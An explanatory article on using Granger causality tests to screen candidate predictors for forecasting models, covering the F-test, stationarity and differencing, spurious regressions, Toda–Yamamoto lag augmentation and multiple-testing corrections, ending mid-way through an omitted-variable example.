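# Granger causality tests as a screen for predictors in forecasting models

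## How the Granger test works and how it is used to screen predictors

A Granger causality test is a statistical test of whether the past values of one time series help predict another, beyond what the second series' own past values can predict. A time series is a series of values recorded at regular intervals, such as monthly unemployment or hourly electricity demand. The economist Clive Granger published the idea in 1969, and it became a standard tool in economics. Neuroscientists, climate researchers and engineers also use it.

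Forecasters use the Granger test to screen candidate predictors, which are series that might help forecast a target series. There are often dozens or hundreds of candidates, and putting them all into the model usually makes the forecast worse, because each one adds coefficients that the forecaster has to estimate from limited data, and the errors in those estimates carry into the forecast. So the forecaster first tests every candidate against the target, drops the ones that fail, and fits the model on the rest. The test is meant to exclude series that rise and fall with the target but don't help predict where it will go next, which screening by simple correlation would keep.

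### A definition about prediction

*Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) defines causality by comparing two hypothetical predictions of a series Y. One uses all the information in the universe, and the other uses all of it except the past of another series, X. If the prediction that includes the past of X has the smaller error variance, X "causes" Y.

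Granger called the universe of information "completely unreal" and cut the definition down until someone could test it. A chosen set of series replaces the universe, and only linear predictions count. In the smallest version the set holds just the target y and one candidate x, and x Granger-causes y if

$$\sigma^2(y \mid \text{past } y,\ \text{past } x) \;<\; \sigma^2(y \mid \text{past } y)$$

where σ² is the variance of the error that the best linear prediction leaves.

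A variable can pass the Granger test without causing the outcome. A falling barometer would pass because it helps to predict rain, although it does not make it rain. Granger wrote that the definition rests entirely on predictability. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, likewise warns engineers that the predictive relations the method finds among measured signals need not match the mechanisms that produce the signals. Forecasters can accept this limit because a variable like the barometer is useful to them even if it is not a cause. Estima's *(Granger) Causality*, a manual page for the statistics package RATS, says that the criterion "really only tells us whether we can use a more restricted model". A forecaster screening predictors needs to know just that, because the restricted model is the one that leaves x out.

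The test result holds only for the chosen set of variables. If the set omits a third series that drives both x and y, x can pass the test simply because it carries information about that series.

### Two regressions and an F statistic

In practice the test compares two regressions. One predicts the target from its own lags, a lag being an earlier value of a series. With a lag length of L, the regression includes the last L values:

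$$y_t = a + b_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + b_L y_{t-L} + e_t$$

A forecast from this equation alone is the autoregressive (AR) benchmark. The other regression adds the same number of lags of the candidate:

$$y_t = a + b_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + b_L y_{t-L} + c_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + c_L x_{t-L} + u_t$$

The test includes the target's own lags because most economic series resemble their recent past, so those lags alone give a decent forecast (Stock and Watson 2003, *Forecasting Output and Inflation*). A candidate predictor that only repeats the information in those lags does not improve the forecast.

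The null hypothesis is that all the candidate's coefficients are zero: c₁ = c₂ = … = c_L = 0. To test it, the analyst computes the residual sum of squares (RSS) of each regression, which is the total of the squared gaps between the fitted and the actual values. The longer regression can never have the larger RSS, because extra variables always soak up a little noise. What matters is whether the drop is bigger than noise would explain. Korfiatis (2026), in *grangersearch*, a paper that introduces a program for running many such tests at once, gives the usual statistic:

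$$F = \frac{(RSS_R - RSS_U)/L}{RSS_U/(T - 2L - 1)}$$

R marks the short (restricted) regression, U marks the long (unrestricted) one, and T is the number of usable observations. The denominator subtracts 2L + 1 because the long regression has that many coefficients. The analyst uses F to get a p-value, the probability of an F at least this large if the candidate's true coefficients were all zero.

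An invented example shows the arithmetic. A shop has 107 months of ice-cream sales and, as a candidate, 107 months of web searches for swimming pools. With two lags, the first two months serve only as lags, so T is 105. Sales regressed on their own two lags leave an RSS of 220, and adding two lags of the searches brings it down to 200. Then

$$F = \frac{(220 - 200)/2}{200/(105 - 4 - 1)} = \frac{10}{2} = 5$$

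With 2 and 100 degrees of freedom, an F of 5 has a p-value of about 0.0085. A candidate with no predictive value would produce an F at least this large less than 1% of the time, so the searches pass at the usual cutoff of 0.05. Suppose a second candidate, the price of sugar, lowers the RSS only to 212. Its F is 1.89, with a p-value of 0.16, so it fails.

The p-value depends on both the size of the improvement and the length of the record. The searches removed 9% of the squared error, but with only 25 usable months, the same reduction would have given an F of 1 and a p-value of 0.39. With 1,005 months, a candidate that removed only 1% would pass with a p-value of 0.007.

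Two adjustments to the test are common. If the variance of the errors changes over time, Stock and Watson advise using a version of the F-statistic that allows for this. Forecasts several periods ahead need a further correction because the errors of overlapping forecasts are correlated.

### One candidate at a time, or all together

The test above uses a single pair of series. A more demanding version includes the other candidate predictors in both regressions and tests whether the series being screened still improves the prediction. This is usually done with a vector autoregression (VAR), which regresses each of several series on the past values of all of them. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, documents an example with the US money supply, consumer prices and GDP that tests whether each variable Granger-causes another given the third. Block tests drop or keep a whole group of series at once.

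Testing candidates separately and testing them jointly can give different results for the same candidate. For example, two weather stations ten kilometres apart may each pass when tested alone as predictors of electricity demand, but fail when tested together because each supplies nearly all the other's information. A forecaster who drops both stations because each fails in the joint test loses the weather information, while one who relies on the separate tests keeps both and has to estimate an extra set of coefficients. Elvira notes that pairwise tests are also prone to false positives when something unmeasured drives both series. In screening, a false positive is a candidate that passes despite having no predictive content.

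Testing all candidates jointly can require more coefficients than the data can support. With 100 candidates and four lags of each series, the regression for the target has 4 coefficients on its own lags, 400 on the candidates' lags and a constant, for a total of 405. A hundred years of quarterly data provides only 400 observations. Well before that limit, the test loses power, so it misses real effects more often. Joint testing is therefore hardest when there are many candidates, which is when forecasters most want to screen them. Pairwise tests are an easy substitute, and the standard Granger test function in statsmodels, a widely used Python library, accepts only two series.

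### The screening procedure, step by step

The first step is to make each series stationary, which means that its mean, variance and autocorrelations (correlations with its own earlier values) do not change over time. The F test assumes stationarity, and two series can look related only because both have trends. The usual method is differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous period.

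Aptech, the company behind the statistics package GAUSS, gives an example using five years of oil and gold prices. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test could not reject the hypothesis that shocks to the series never fade for either price, and the KPSS test rejected the hypothesis of stationarity for both. So the analyst differenced both series. *MixBench-TS* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models that handle many series, automates the same decision. It detects the length of the seasonal cycle, removes the seasonality by differencing, and then uses an ADF test to choose up to two further rounds of differencing for each series. If the two series in a pair need different numbers of rounds, both get the larger number.

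The choice of transformation changes what the test measures. After differencing, the test checks whether changes in the oil price predict changes in the gold price, and it no longer captures a lasting relation between the two price levels. Korfiatis recommends a vector error correction model instead for series that are nonstationary but share a common trend.

The analyst next chooses the lag length. Too few lags miss a slow effect, and too many waste data. Analysts often choose the length with an information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra coefficients. The two common ones are the Akaike (AIC) and Bayesian (BIC) criteria. BIC has the heavier penalty and tends to pick fewer lags. Other analysts try several lengths and compare the results. By default, the statsmodels function returns a result for every length up to a maximum, and the user has to decide which to use.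 Korfiatis's program, given a range of lengths, reports the smallest p-value it finds for each pair. This is convenient, but it gives a worthless candidate several chances to get a low p-value. Aptech's *grangerTest*, the manual page for the test in GAUSS, tells users to choose the length before they test.

Then the analyst runs the test on every candidate, pairwise or jointly, and uses the p-values to decide which to keep. Most people apply a cutoff, usually 0.05. The choice of cutoff can greatly change which candidates are kept, as in Korfiatis's demonstration with quarterly Canadian data from 1980 to 2000. With unemployment as the target and two lags, the p-values are 0.000003 for employment, 0.039 for real wages and 0.078 for labour productivity. A cutoff of 0.01 keeps one candidate, 0.05 keeps two and 0.10 keeps all three. Korfiatis uses the series as supplied, without differencing,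 so the figures are more useful as an illustration of cutoffs than as a finding about Canada. In Aptech's example, oil has a p-value of 0.093 as a predictor of gold, and the analyst counts it as a pass at the 10% level.

The alternative is to rank the candidates by p-value or some measure of strength and keep the best few. *MixBench-TS* computes a partial R², the share of the remaining squared error that the candidate removes, and corrects it for the number of coefficients. In the ice-cream example, the partial R² would be 9% before the correction. *ELATE* (2025), a system in which a language model invents new features for forecasting, combines both approaches. It gives a feature a score of zero if the p-value is 0.05 or more, and otherwise scores it by the size of a regression coefficient.

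When many candidates are tested, some worthless ones will pass by luck, about five in every hundred at a cutoff of 0.05. Korfiatis suggests stricter cutoffs for large searches. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (Gupta and De, 2026) uses Granger tests as one of eleven methods for ranking candidates and adjusts for the number of tests by default.

The forecaster then fits the forecasting model on the candidates that passed the screen. The model can be a VAR, a single regression or a neural network, and this choice affects how well the screen works because the standard test checks only for linear effects. Suppose electricity demand rises on very hot days and on very cold days. A straight line through that pattern may be nearly flat, so temperature could fail the test although a neural network would have made good use of it. A candidate that fails the screen despite having real predictive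 content is a missed signal.

### Checking the forecasts on later data

The test described so far is in-sample, meaning that the analyst computes it on the same data used to estimate the model. An out-of-sample test uses forecasts of data that were not used in the estimation. Because waiting for new data would take years, forecasters simulate such a test with historical data. In the routine Stock and Watson describe, the researcher estimates the model on data up to the end of 1989 and uses it to forecast the first quarter of 1990, then moves forward one quarter at a time and repeats the process to the end of the record.

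The usual yardstick is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average of the squared misses. Dividing the model's MSFE by that of a benchmark, most often the AR benchmark, gives the relative MSFE:

$$\text{relative MSFE} = \frac{\sum_t (y_{t+h} - \hat{y}^{\,\text{model}}_{t+h})^2}{\sum_t (y_{t+h} - \hat{y}^{\,\text{benchmark}}_{t+h})^2}$$

The sums run over all the simulated forecasts, and h is the number of periods ahead being forecast. A relative MSFE below 1 means the model did better than the AR benchmark. If the benchmark has an MSFE of 2.5 and the model with the surviving candidates has 2.3, the relative MSFE is 0.92, an 8% improvement. A value slightly below 1 can be due to chance, particularly over a short test period.

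Here too the forecaster has several choices, including where the test period starts, how far ahead to forecast, and whether to estimate on the whole past or on a moving window of recent years. But Stock and Watson insist that all model selection and estimation must use only data from before the forecast, and this rule covers screening because screening is a form of model selection. A forecaster who screens candidates on the full record and then tests the model on the last ten years has already used those years to pick the predictors, so the relative MSFE will look better than it should.

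Granger came to think that comparing out-of-sample forecasts was the proper test of his definition of causality. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) studied whether total advertising in the US economy drives consumer spending. They used in-sample correlations only to suggest the form of the model. To test for causality, they compared one-step forecasts over a later period, with and without the other series, because they considered this closer to the spirit of the definition than comparing variances. They could not reject the hypothesis that advertising does not cause consumption, and they found some evidence that consumption causes advertising. The F test that most people now run as "the Granger test" is the in-sample version.

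### The screen in software and in a power-load forecast

Stock and Watson wrote in 2003 that in-sample significance tests such as Granger's were the most common econometric way to identify a potentially useful predictor. Software has since automated this screening. IBM's *TCM node*, a documentation page for the company's SPSS range, describes a procedure in which the user names the targets and a set of candidate inputs. The program then builds an autoregressive model for each target that "includes only those inputs that have a causal relationship with the target", where causal means Granger-causal. According to the page, the data must contain more observations than the model would have coefficients if it included every candidate.

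In Orange, a free data-mining program, the user picks a confidence level and a maximum lag, and the program lists which series Granger-cause which. Orange's manual page, *Granger Causality*, describes the series that pass as "good candidates to have in the same VAR model", but adds that passing does not establish a real causal relationship. Aptech's tutorial makes the strongest claims, concluding that proper model selection can save computing time, make models more reliable and improve forecasting. Its worked example stops at the p-values for oil and gold, however, and includes no forecast to support the claim about forecasting.

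Min, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a complete pipeline for forecasting the load on a power system in *A multi-source data power load forecasting method*. They had 128,156 load readings, taken every 15 minutes from January 2018 to August 2021, and 1,345 days of weather records. From these they built 40 candidate features covering the weather, the calendar and summaries of the load.

They first used three kinds of correlation coefficient to select 14 features, two with correlations above 0.7 and the others between 0.2 and 0.5 in absolute value. Then they computed copula entropy, a measure of dependence that also picks up nonlinear relations, and ran Granger F tests with a cutoff of 0.05. The same 14 features stood out on copula entropy and passed the Granger test, so they kept all 14.

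The predictors that passed the screen include year, quarter, month and hour, although Granger had written that the theory was "not relevant for nonstochastic variables", and calendar variables are nonstochastic. A forecaster already knows tomorrow's date and doesn't need to infer anything from its lags. Another predictor that passed is the average load for the day of the reading. As described in the paper, this average uses all 96 of the day's readings, including those taken after the forecast is made. Such a feature will do well on almost any test of predictive content, but it would not be available in live use.

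Min and colleagues then split the data 7:2:1 into training, validation and test sets and compared eleven neural network designs. The best, which runs a convolutional and a recurrent network side by side, had an average error of 1.453% in forecasting the load in the test set. They did not report results for a network trained on all 40 features, so their results cannot show whether or how the screening affected the accuracy of the forecasts.

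## Why highly correlated series can fail as predictors

Two series can move together for decades and still be no use for forecasting each other. Sometimes both drift so slowly that a high correlation between them is mostly chance. In other cases, the candidate predictor adds nothing to the information in the target's own past values. A third series may also drive both, in which case the candidate may forecast well for years and then stop working. The Granger test usually rejects candidates that only drift or add no new information, but it passes many that share a driver with the target, and its p-values can be wrong on trending data.

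### Correlation between series that drift

Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages held in the Church of England fell, and so did the death rate. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, reported a correlation of 0.95 between the two. If the two series were unrelated and their 46 annual values were independent, the sample correlation would have a standard deviation of 1/√46, or 0.147. The observed value is more than six times that, so by the usual test the odds against a correlation this large arising by chance are many millions to one.

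Yule nevertheless called the correlation "sheer nonsense". He also disliked the stock explanation that both series depend on time, since time is not a cause. In his view the correlation was a fluke that would disappear in a much longer record, and the usual formula gave a badly wrong estimate of how often such flukes happen. The formula assumes that each year's value is independent of the year before, which is far from true of either series.

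Yule's example uses two sine waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle their correlation is zero. But in a short window each wave usually rises or falls almost in a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1. An observer whose records cover a tenth of the cycle will nearly always find a strong correlation, and its sign depends on where the window falls.

Yule then built artificial series and calculated 600 correlations of each kind between samples of ten values. For purely random values, the correlations had a standard deviation of about a third, as theory predicts. For random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, it was 0.51. Nearly a third of the random-walk correlations exceeded 0.6 in absolute value, close to the 5% significance cutoff of about 0.63 for ten independent values. The correlations were most misleading for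 series whose steps also resemble the steps before them, so that the series rise or fall for long stretches. For these series, 58% of the correlations exceeded 0.8 in absolute value, split about evenly between positive and negative.

Regressions can find strong relations between random walks that are unrelated. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and regressed one on the other. A test at the 5% level should find a relation in about 5 of 100 such trials, but it found one in 76. With five unrelated random walks as regressors, it found one in 96, and the regressions explained an average of 59% of the target's variance, after adjusting for the number of regressors. In a preliminary run with one regressor, the t-statistic averaged 4.5 in absolute value, compared with the textbook value of 0.8 for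 unrelated series. They calculated that it would have to reach about 11.2, instead of the usual 2, to be significant at the 5% level. When they regressed the changes in the random walks on each other instead, the test found a relation in only 2 to 10 of 100 trials, roughly the expected rate.

A longer record makes this worse. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that when independent random walks are regressed on each other, the t and F statistics increase without limit as the sample grows, so a test with any fixed cutoff ends up rejecting every time. This happens because a random walk does not reliably return to an average level. A sample of 10,000 values contains long swings just as a sample of 50 does, but the ordinary standard error is calculated as if all 10,000 values were independent.

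### A worked example without trends

Random walks are an extreme case, but making every series stationary before screening is not enough to prevent spurious results, as Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998) showed in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*. They used AR(1) series, in which each value is a fixed fraction φ of the previous value plus a new random shock. When φ is below 1, such a series is stationary, so it wanders but tends to return to its average.

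Bartlett's formula, named after the statistician Maurice Bartlett, gives the approximate variance of the sample correlation r between two independent series of length T:

$$\operatorname{var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)$$

Here ρ(k) is a series' correlation with itself k periods earlier. If either series has no memory, every term except k = 0 is zero, the sum is 1, and the standard deviation is the familiar 1/√T. In an AR(1) series ρ(k) is φ to the power |k|, so for two series with the same φ the sum becomes

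$$\operatorname{var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

With φ = 0.9 and T = 100, the variance of the sample correlation is 1.81/0.19 divided by 100, or 0.095, and the standard deviation is 0.31. The ordinary test uses a standard deviation of 0.10, so it treats any correlation beyond about ±0.196 as significant. That cutoff is only 0.64 true standard deviations from zero, and a normal variable falls beyond it in either direction about 53% of the time, so the test's actual error rate is about half instead of the nominal 5%. The 100 observations hold about as much information on the correlation as ten or eleven independent ones would.

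In 1,000 simulated pairs with these settings, Granger and colleagues got a rejection rate of 51.5%. Their results for other settings show how the error depends on persistence and on the length of the record:

| Observations | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.75 | φ = 0.9 | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3% | 29.1% | 51.5% | 77.0% |
| 500 | 16.3% | 31.5% | 51.6% | 90.0% |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 29.4% | 52.5% | 94.5% |
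| 10,000 | 12.2% | 30.6% | 52.3% | 97.6% |

For the stationary series, more data doesn't change the false positive rate, because the true spread and the assumed spread shrink at the same rate. But the chance correlations get smaller. With 10,000 observations and φ = 0.9, a typical one is around 0.03, and a forecaster who looks at its size as well as its p-value would ignore it. With 100 observations it is around 0.3, about as large as several correlations that Min and colleagues accepted when selecting features for their power-load forecast.

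The rejection rate is inflated only when both series are persistent. When one of the two had no autocorrelation, the rate stayed near 5% however persistent the other was. A common fix is to leave the regression unchanged and widen the standard error to allow for autocorrelation, but in the example this only lowered the rejection rate from 51.5% to 30.6%.

Granger and colleagues recommend changing the regression instead by adding lags of the target, which the Granger test already includes. In the example, the target equals 0.9 times its last value plus a shock. Once the regression includes the last value, only the shock is left to explain, and the shocks are uncorrelated over time. All but one of the terms in Bartlett's sum then drop out, and the standard deviation returns to about 0.10, as the test assumes. A Granger test of this pair therefore passes the worthless candidate about 5% of the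 time, while a test of the raw correlation would pass it half the time. These rates apply to a single pair chosen in advance, and searching through many series would add more coincidental matches.

### Series that repeat the target's own past

A candidate can also be related to the target in a perfectly real way and still add nothing. Suppose a trade newsletter prints last month's ice-cream sales each month, with some random survey error:

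$$x_t = y_{t-1} + v_t$$

If sales follow the AR(1) process with φ = 0.9 and the survey error v has the same variance as the monthly shocks to sales, the newsletter's figure has a correlation of 0.83 with sales in the month it appears and 0.74 with sales in the month after. Both correlations will hold up in new data. A forecaster who used the newsletter alone to predict next month's sales would explain 55% of the variance.

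The shop's own sales for the current month explain 81% of the variance in next month's sales. Adding the newsletter leaves that figure at 81%, because the remaining error is next month's shock, and a noisy copy of old sales contains no information about it. The newsletter's true coefficient is zero, so it fails the Granger test except in the usual 5% of cases, when it passes by chance. Granger and Newbold divide the target into a part that its own past explains and a residual that it does not. They argued that a forecaster choosing other series should try to explain only the residual. Raw correlation mixes the two, and in a persistent series the part explained by the past is much larger.

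The test screens out such copies only if it includes enough of the target's own lags. Suppose sales also depend on sales twelve months earlier, and the candidate is a table, printed each month, that shows what the shop sold in the coming month a year before. In a test with two lags, the table passes because it supplies the twelfth lag, which the regression left out. With twelve lags of sales, the regression already includes that information, and the table fails. A forecaster who used two lags would learn correctly that last year's sales matter, but could have taken those figures from the shop's own books, without the table's errors.

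A second measurement of the same quantity can still improve a forecast when the first contains errors. Elvira lists the absence of measurement noise among the assumptions behind the usual Granger analysis. If the shop's records and the newsletter's count of true sales each have their own errors, the two together give a better estimate of current sales than the records alone. The newsletter's count then helps predict sales, and a long enough record will show this.

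### A common driver that reaches the candidate first

Weather in much of Europe tends to arrive from the west, so a fall in temperature in one town may regularly come a day before a fall in another town further east. The weather front is a common driver that reaches the western town (the candidate predictor) before the eastern one (the target), and the first town's temperature does not cause the second's to fall.

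A small model shows what the test does in such a case. Let the driver z be a series of independent random values with variance 1. It reaches the candidate after one period and the target after two, and each picks up noise of variance 0.25 on the way:

$$x_t = z_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad y_t = z_{t-2} + v_t$$

The target's own past is useless here, so the AR benchmark can only predict the mean and has an MSFE of 1.25. But the candidate x in one period contains the same driver value as y in the next, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The best forecast is 0.8 times the last value of x, which has an MSFE of 0.45 and a relative MSFE of 0.36. The candidate rightly passes the Granger test easily.

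The correlation between x and y in the same period is zero in this model, so a screen based on ordinary correlation would reject an excellent predictor. If the driver affected both series in the same period, their same-period correlation would be 0.8, but the candidate would have no forecasting value. The ordinary screen would still keep it, whereas the Granger test would drop it. The two screens differ less when the driver is persistent, because the series then correlate at many lags.

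Elvira gives a medical example, a simplified model in which breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure, but neither of these affects the other. An analyst who measures only heart rate and blood pressure may find that one Granger-causes the other. In this model, changing heart rate would not change blood pressure, so the link would mislead a doctor choosing a treatment, but it can still help predict the next blood-pressure reading. Elvira counts such links as false positives, but they are correct results when the test is used to screen for predictors.

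The candidate can also drive a hidden series that in turn drives the target, which makes the candidate an indirect cause. The Granger test gives the same result in this case as it does when a hidden series drives both the candidate and the target.

The difference matters when forecasters ask how long the relation will last. In the small model, suppose the route from the driver to the candidate becomes one period slower, so that the candidate receives each value of z at the same time as the target. A forecaster who still predicts 0.8 times the candidate's last value now has an MSFE of 2.05. The relative MSFE is 1.64, so a predictor that had removed nearly two thirds of the squared error now increases it by 64%. No test on the earlier record could have given warning, because the relation did hold during that period.

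The problem is easier if the forecaster can measure the driver itself. In the model, x adds no predictive information to a regression that includes lags of z, so a forecaster using a joint test would drop the candidate as redundant. If nobody can measure the driver, the candidate may provide the best available early information about it. Such a candidate, like the barometer, is worth keeping, but the forecaster should work out what the driver might be and watch for changes in the forecast errors.

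### False passes on trending data

Including the target's own lags removed the spurious correlation in the AR(1) example, where both series were stationary, but it only partly solves the problem with random walks. Maekawa and He (2001), in *On spurious Granger causality*, showed that the F statistic often indicates Granger causality between two independent series when one or both are nonstationary. They derived the statistic's distributions for such series and checked them by simulation. These distributions differ from the standard F distributions, so the p-values that software prints are wrong.

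The trouble is easiest to see with two lags of the candidate. An analyst can rewrite their contribution to the regression as

$$c_1 x_{t-1} + c_2 x_{t-2} = (c_1 + c_2)\,x_{t-1} - c_2\,(x_{t-1} - x_{t-2})$$

Testing that c₁ and c₂ are both zero is the same as testing that both coefficients on the right are zero. One coefficient, c₂, multiplies the change in x, which is stationary if x is a random walk and so causes no difficulty. The other, c₁ + c₂, multiplies the level of x, so testing it resembles the regressions of one random walk on another that Granger and Newbold simulated.

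Sims, Stock and Watson (1990), in *Inference in Linear Time Series Models with Some Unit Roots*, worked out when the ordinary Granger causality test is valid for series with unit roots. A series has a unit root if the effects of shocks never fade, as in a random walk. Two or more such series are cointegrated if some weighted combination of them is stationary, for example the gap between the prices of the same fuel at two ports, which traders keep from growing too wide. In their three-series example, the ordinary test is valid in large samples if the candidate belongs to a cointegrated combination, because the lags of the other series then account for the shared trend and leave a stationary gap to test. If the series are not cointegrated, the test statistic has a non-standard distribution.

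The ordinary test on levels is safe only if the series are tied together in the long run (cointegrated), which is part of what the forecaster wants to find out. Toda and Phillips (1993), in *Vector Autoregressions and Causality*, extended the analysis to systems of any size and called the results for tests in levels "not encouraging". An analyst cannot tell in advance which distribution the test statistic follows without knowing how many unit roots the system has and how the cointegrated combinations involve the candidate predictor. Even then, the distribution often depends on quantities that no table can cover.

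The false positive rate depends on the kind of trend. According to *Spurious Granger Causalities in Integrated Autoregressive Moving Average Processes*, the F statistic for two independent series with unit roots converges to a non-standard distribution as the record grows. The false positive rate is therefore wrong but does not climb towards 100%, whereas it does when the regression omits the target's own lags. If one series has a unit root and the other varies around a fixed straight-line trend, F grows in proportion to the length of the record, so the pair will always pass the test given enough data.

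### What differencing removes

The standard advice is to difference trending series before testing. Granger and Newbold cited a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one type of spending, for 1947 to 1962, that had an adjusted R² of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes. They recommended differencing highly autocorrelated series until someone found a better procedure, though they did not think it would always work. They suggested building models with and without differencing and comparing the results.

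Differencing goes wrong when the series are cointegrated. Suppose the wholesale price of fuel, x, is a random walk, and each month the retail price, y, closes a tenth of the gap between them:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = 0.1\,(x_{t-1} - y_{t-1}) + e_t$$

The wholesale price helps to predict the retail price. If the monthly shocks to both have a variance of 1, the gap between the two prices explains 9.5% of the variance of next month's change in the retail price. But a regression on past changes leaves out this gap, because it is a difference between levels. A regression with one lag uses only last month's changes in the two prices, which together explain just 0.9% because they reflect only the newest part of a gap that may have been building up for a year. An effect that small reaches the 0.05 cutoff only with more than 400 months of data, so the wholesale price would fail the screen in most real records.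 Adding more lags captures more of the gap but requires estimating more coefficients.

In *Granger Causality Test with Non-Stationary Data*, a post on Estima's user forum, Tom Doan accepts a test on differences only when the analyst has ruled out cointegration. The error correction model that Korfiatis recommends for cointegrated series adds last period's deviation from the series' long-run relationship to the regression on changes. Toda and Phillips found tests in these models more promising than tests in levels, but not free of the same difficulties.

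The analyst also has to find out which case applies. In *Meta-Granger Causality Testing*, Bruns and Stern (2015) give the textbook rule, which is to use levels for stationary series, differences for series with unit roots that are not cointegrated, and an error correction model for cointegrated series. They add that unit-root tests have little power in small samples, and that choosing the model by preliminary tests biases the Granger test that follows. Sims and colleagues had the same worry. When a preliminary test gives a p-value of 0.10 or 0.15, the analyst could run the Granger test under both assumptions, but the two results will often differ, and there is no theoretical basis for choosing between them.

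Differencing does not fully remove some trends. Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés (2008), in *Granger-Causality in the presence of structural breaks*, proved that when series have a break in their trend or average level, a test can show Granger causality where none exists, even after differencing. Differencing turns a trend that changes slope into a series that jumps from one level to another. Two unrelated series that both jump during the record will look related for much the same reason as Yule's marriages and deaths.

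### Extra lags that the test leaves out

Hiro Toda and Taku Yamamoto proposed a way around the preliminary tests in 1995. It works on the levels of the series, and the analyst does not have to know whether they are cointegrated. As Bruns and Stern describe it, the method adds lags to the regression and then leaves them out of the test. For a target y and a candidate x the steps are:

1. Find d, the largest number of times that any of the series might need differencing to become stationary. For most economic series it is 1.
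2. Choose the lag length p for a VAR in levels, usually with an information criterion.
3. Estimate the VAR with p + d lags of every series.
4. In the equation for y, test whether the coefficients on the first p lags of x are all zero. Put no restriction on the last d.
5. Compare the resulting Wald statistic, a relative of F, with a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom.

With p = 1 and d = 1 the regression has two lags of x and the test covers only c₁. The same kind of rearrangement as before shows why this helps:

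$$c_1 x_{t-1} + c_2 x_{t-2} = c_1\,(x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}) + (c_1 + c_2)\,x_{t-2}$$

Now c₁ multiplies a change, which is stationary. The extra lag absorbs the trending part, and the test excludes that lag's coefficient. The statistic therefore follows the standard distribution in large samples whether x is stationary or a random walk.

On a help page, Estima calls the method "incorrect as a method for testing Granger causality". The result depends on knowing the correct p, which no one does in practice, and on the coefficient of the extra lag being zero. If c₁ is zero and c₂ is not, x helps to predict y through a lag that the test leaves out. Bruns and Stern report that the Akaike criterion tends to pick too many lags in small samples, and that tests on these overfitted models detect Granger causality too often.

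The extra lag weakens the test even when p is correct. In the fuel example the correct p is 1, so the test uses only the latest monthly change in the wholesale price to assess its predictive value, just as the test on differences did. It would need nearly 400 months of data for the relation to reach the cutoff in an average sample. An ordinary test on levels, which is valid here because the two prices are cointegrated, needs roughly a tenth of that. The extra lag guards against false positives among trending candidates, but it makes the test more likely to miss predictors tied to the target in the long run.

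Bauer and Maynard (2010), in *Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing*, extended the approach to series that are hard to classify, including some that are nearly random walks and others whose autocorrelations die out very slowly. A forecaster can therefore run one test without first deciding which kind of persistence each candidate has.

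## Theory of testing many predictors one at a time

A p-value describes a single test, but a forecaster who screens candidates may run hundreds. Most of the candidates that pass can be useless, even if the forecaster has dealt with trends and chosen the lags well enough that each p-value is correct. Testing candidates separately also causes errors, because the result for one series depends on which other series the regression leaves out.

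### How many of the survivors are useful

Suppose a forecaster tests 500 candidates, of which 20 have real predictive content. If each of the 20 has a 60% chance of passing at the 5% level, on average 12 of them pass. About 24 of the 480 useless series, or 5%, also pass by chance. The forecaster is left with about 36 predictors, two thirds of which are useless.

The 5% error rate is the share of useless series that pass, but the share of passing series that are useless also depends on how many of the candidates are useful. If 200 of the 500 had been useful, about 120 useful and 15 useless series would have passed, and only one in nine of the passing series would have been a false positive.

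The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, here 0.05/500 = 0.0001. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the screen at or below 5%, but it also rejects most of the useful predictors. A series with a 60% chance of passing at the 5% level has a t-statistic of about 2.2 on average. To pass at 0.0001 it needs 3.9, which it reaches less than 5% of the time, so only about one of the 20 useful predictors passes.

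Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a middle course in 1995, a procedure that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the candidates that pass. The forecaster chooses a tolerable share q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than qk/m, and keeps the first k candidates. With 500 candidates and q = 20%, the limit is 0.0004 for the smallest p-value and 0.004 for the tenth smallest. The cutoff is therefore looser when many candidates have small p-values.

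In the example, the rules give roughly these averages:

| Rule | p-value cutoff | Useful series kept (of 20) | Useless series kept (of 480) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test | 0.05 | 12 | 24 |
| False discovery rate 50% | 0.016 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| False discovery rate 20% | 0.0018 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| False discovery rate 10% | 0.0004 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Bonferroni | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

At 20%, the forecaster keeps almost four times as many useful predictors as with Bonferroni, along with about one useless predictor. The screen still rejects most of the useful series, because no cutoff can cleanly separate 20 series with an average t-statistic of 2.2 from 480 useless ones. More data would help more than a better rule. Four times as many observations would double the average t-statistic to 4.4, and even Bonferroni would then keep 14 of the 20.

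The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with certain kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version holds under any dependence, but with 500 candidates it divides the tolerated share of false discoveries by about 6.8.

### Hidden signals and proxy signals

None of these cutoffs corrects for what a one-at-a-time regression leaves out. Suppose a shop's sales depend on its own advertising in the previous month, x₁, and on a rival's advertising, x₂:

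$$y_t = 0.5\,x_{1,t-1} - x_{2,t-1} + u_t$$

Both predictors and the error have a variance of 1. The two advertising series have a correlation of 0.5, because each shop tends to answer the other's campaigns. A regression on one predictor alone estimates its net effect θ, which combines its own coefficient with part of the other's:

$$\theta_1 = 0.5 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0, \qquad \theta_2 = -1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.75$$

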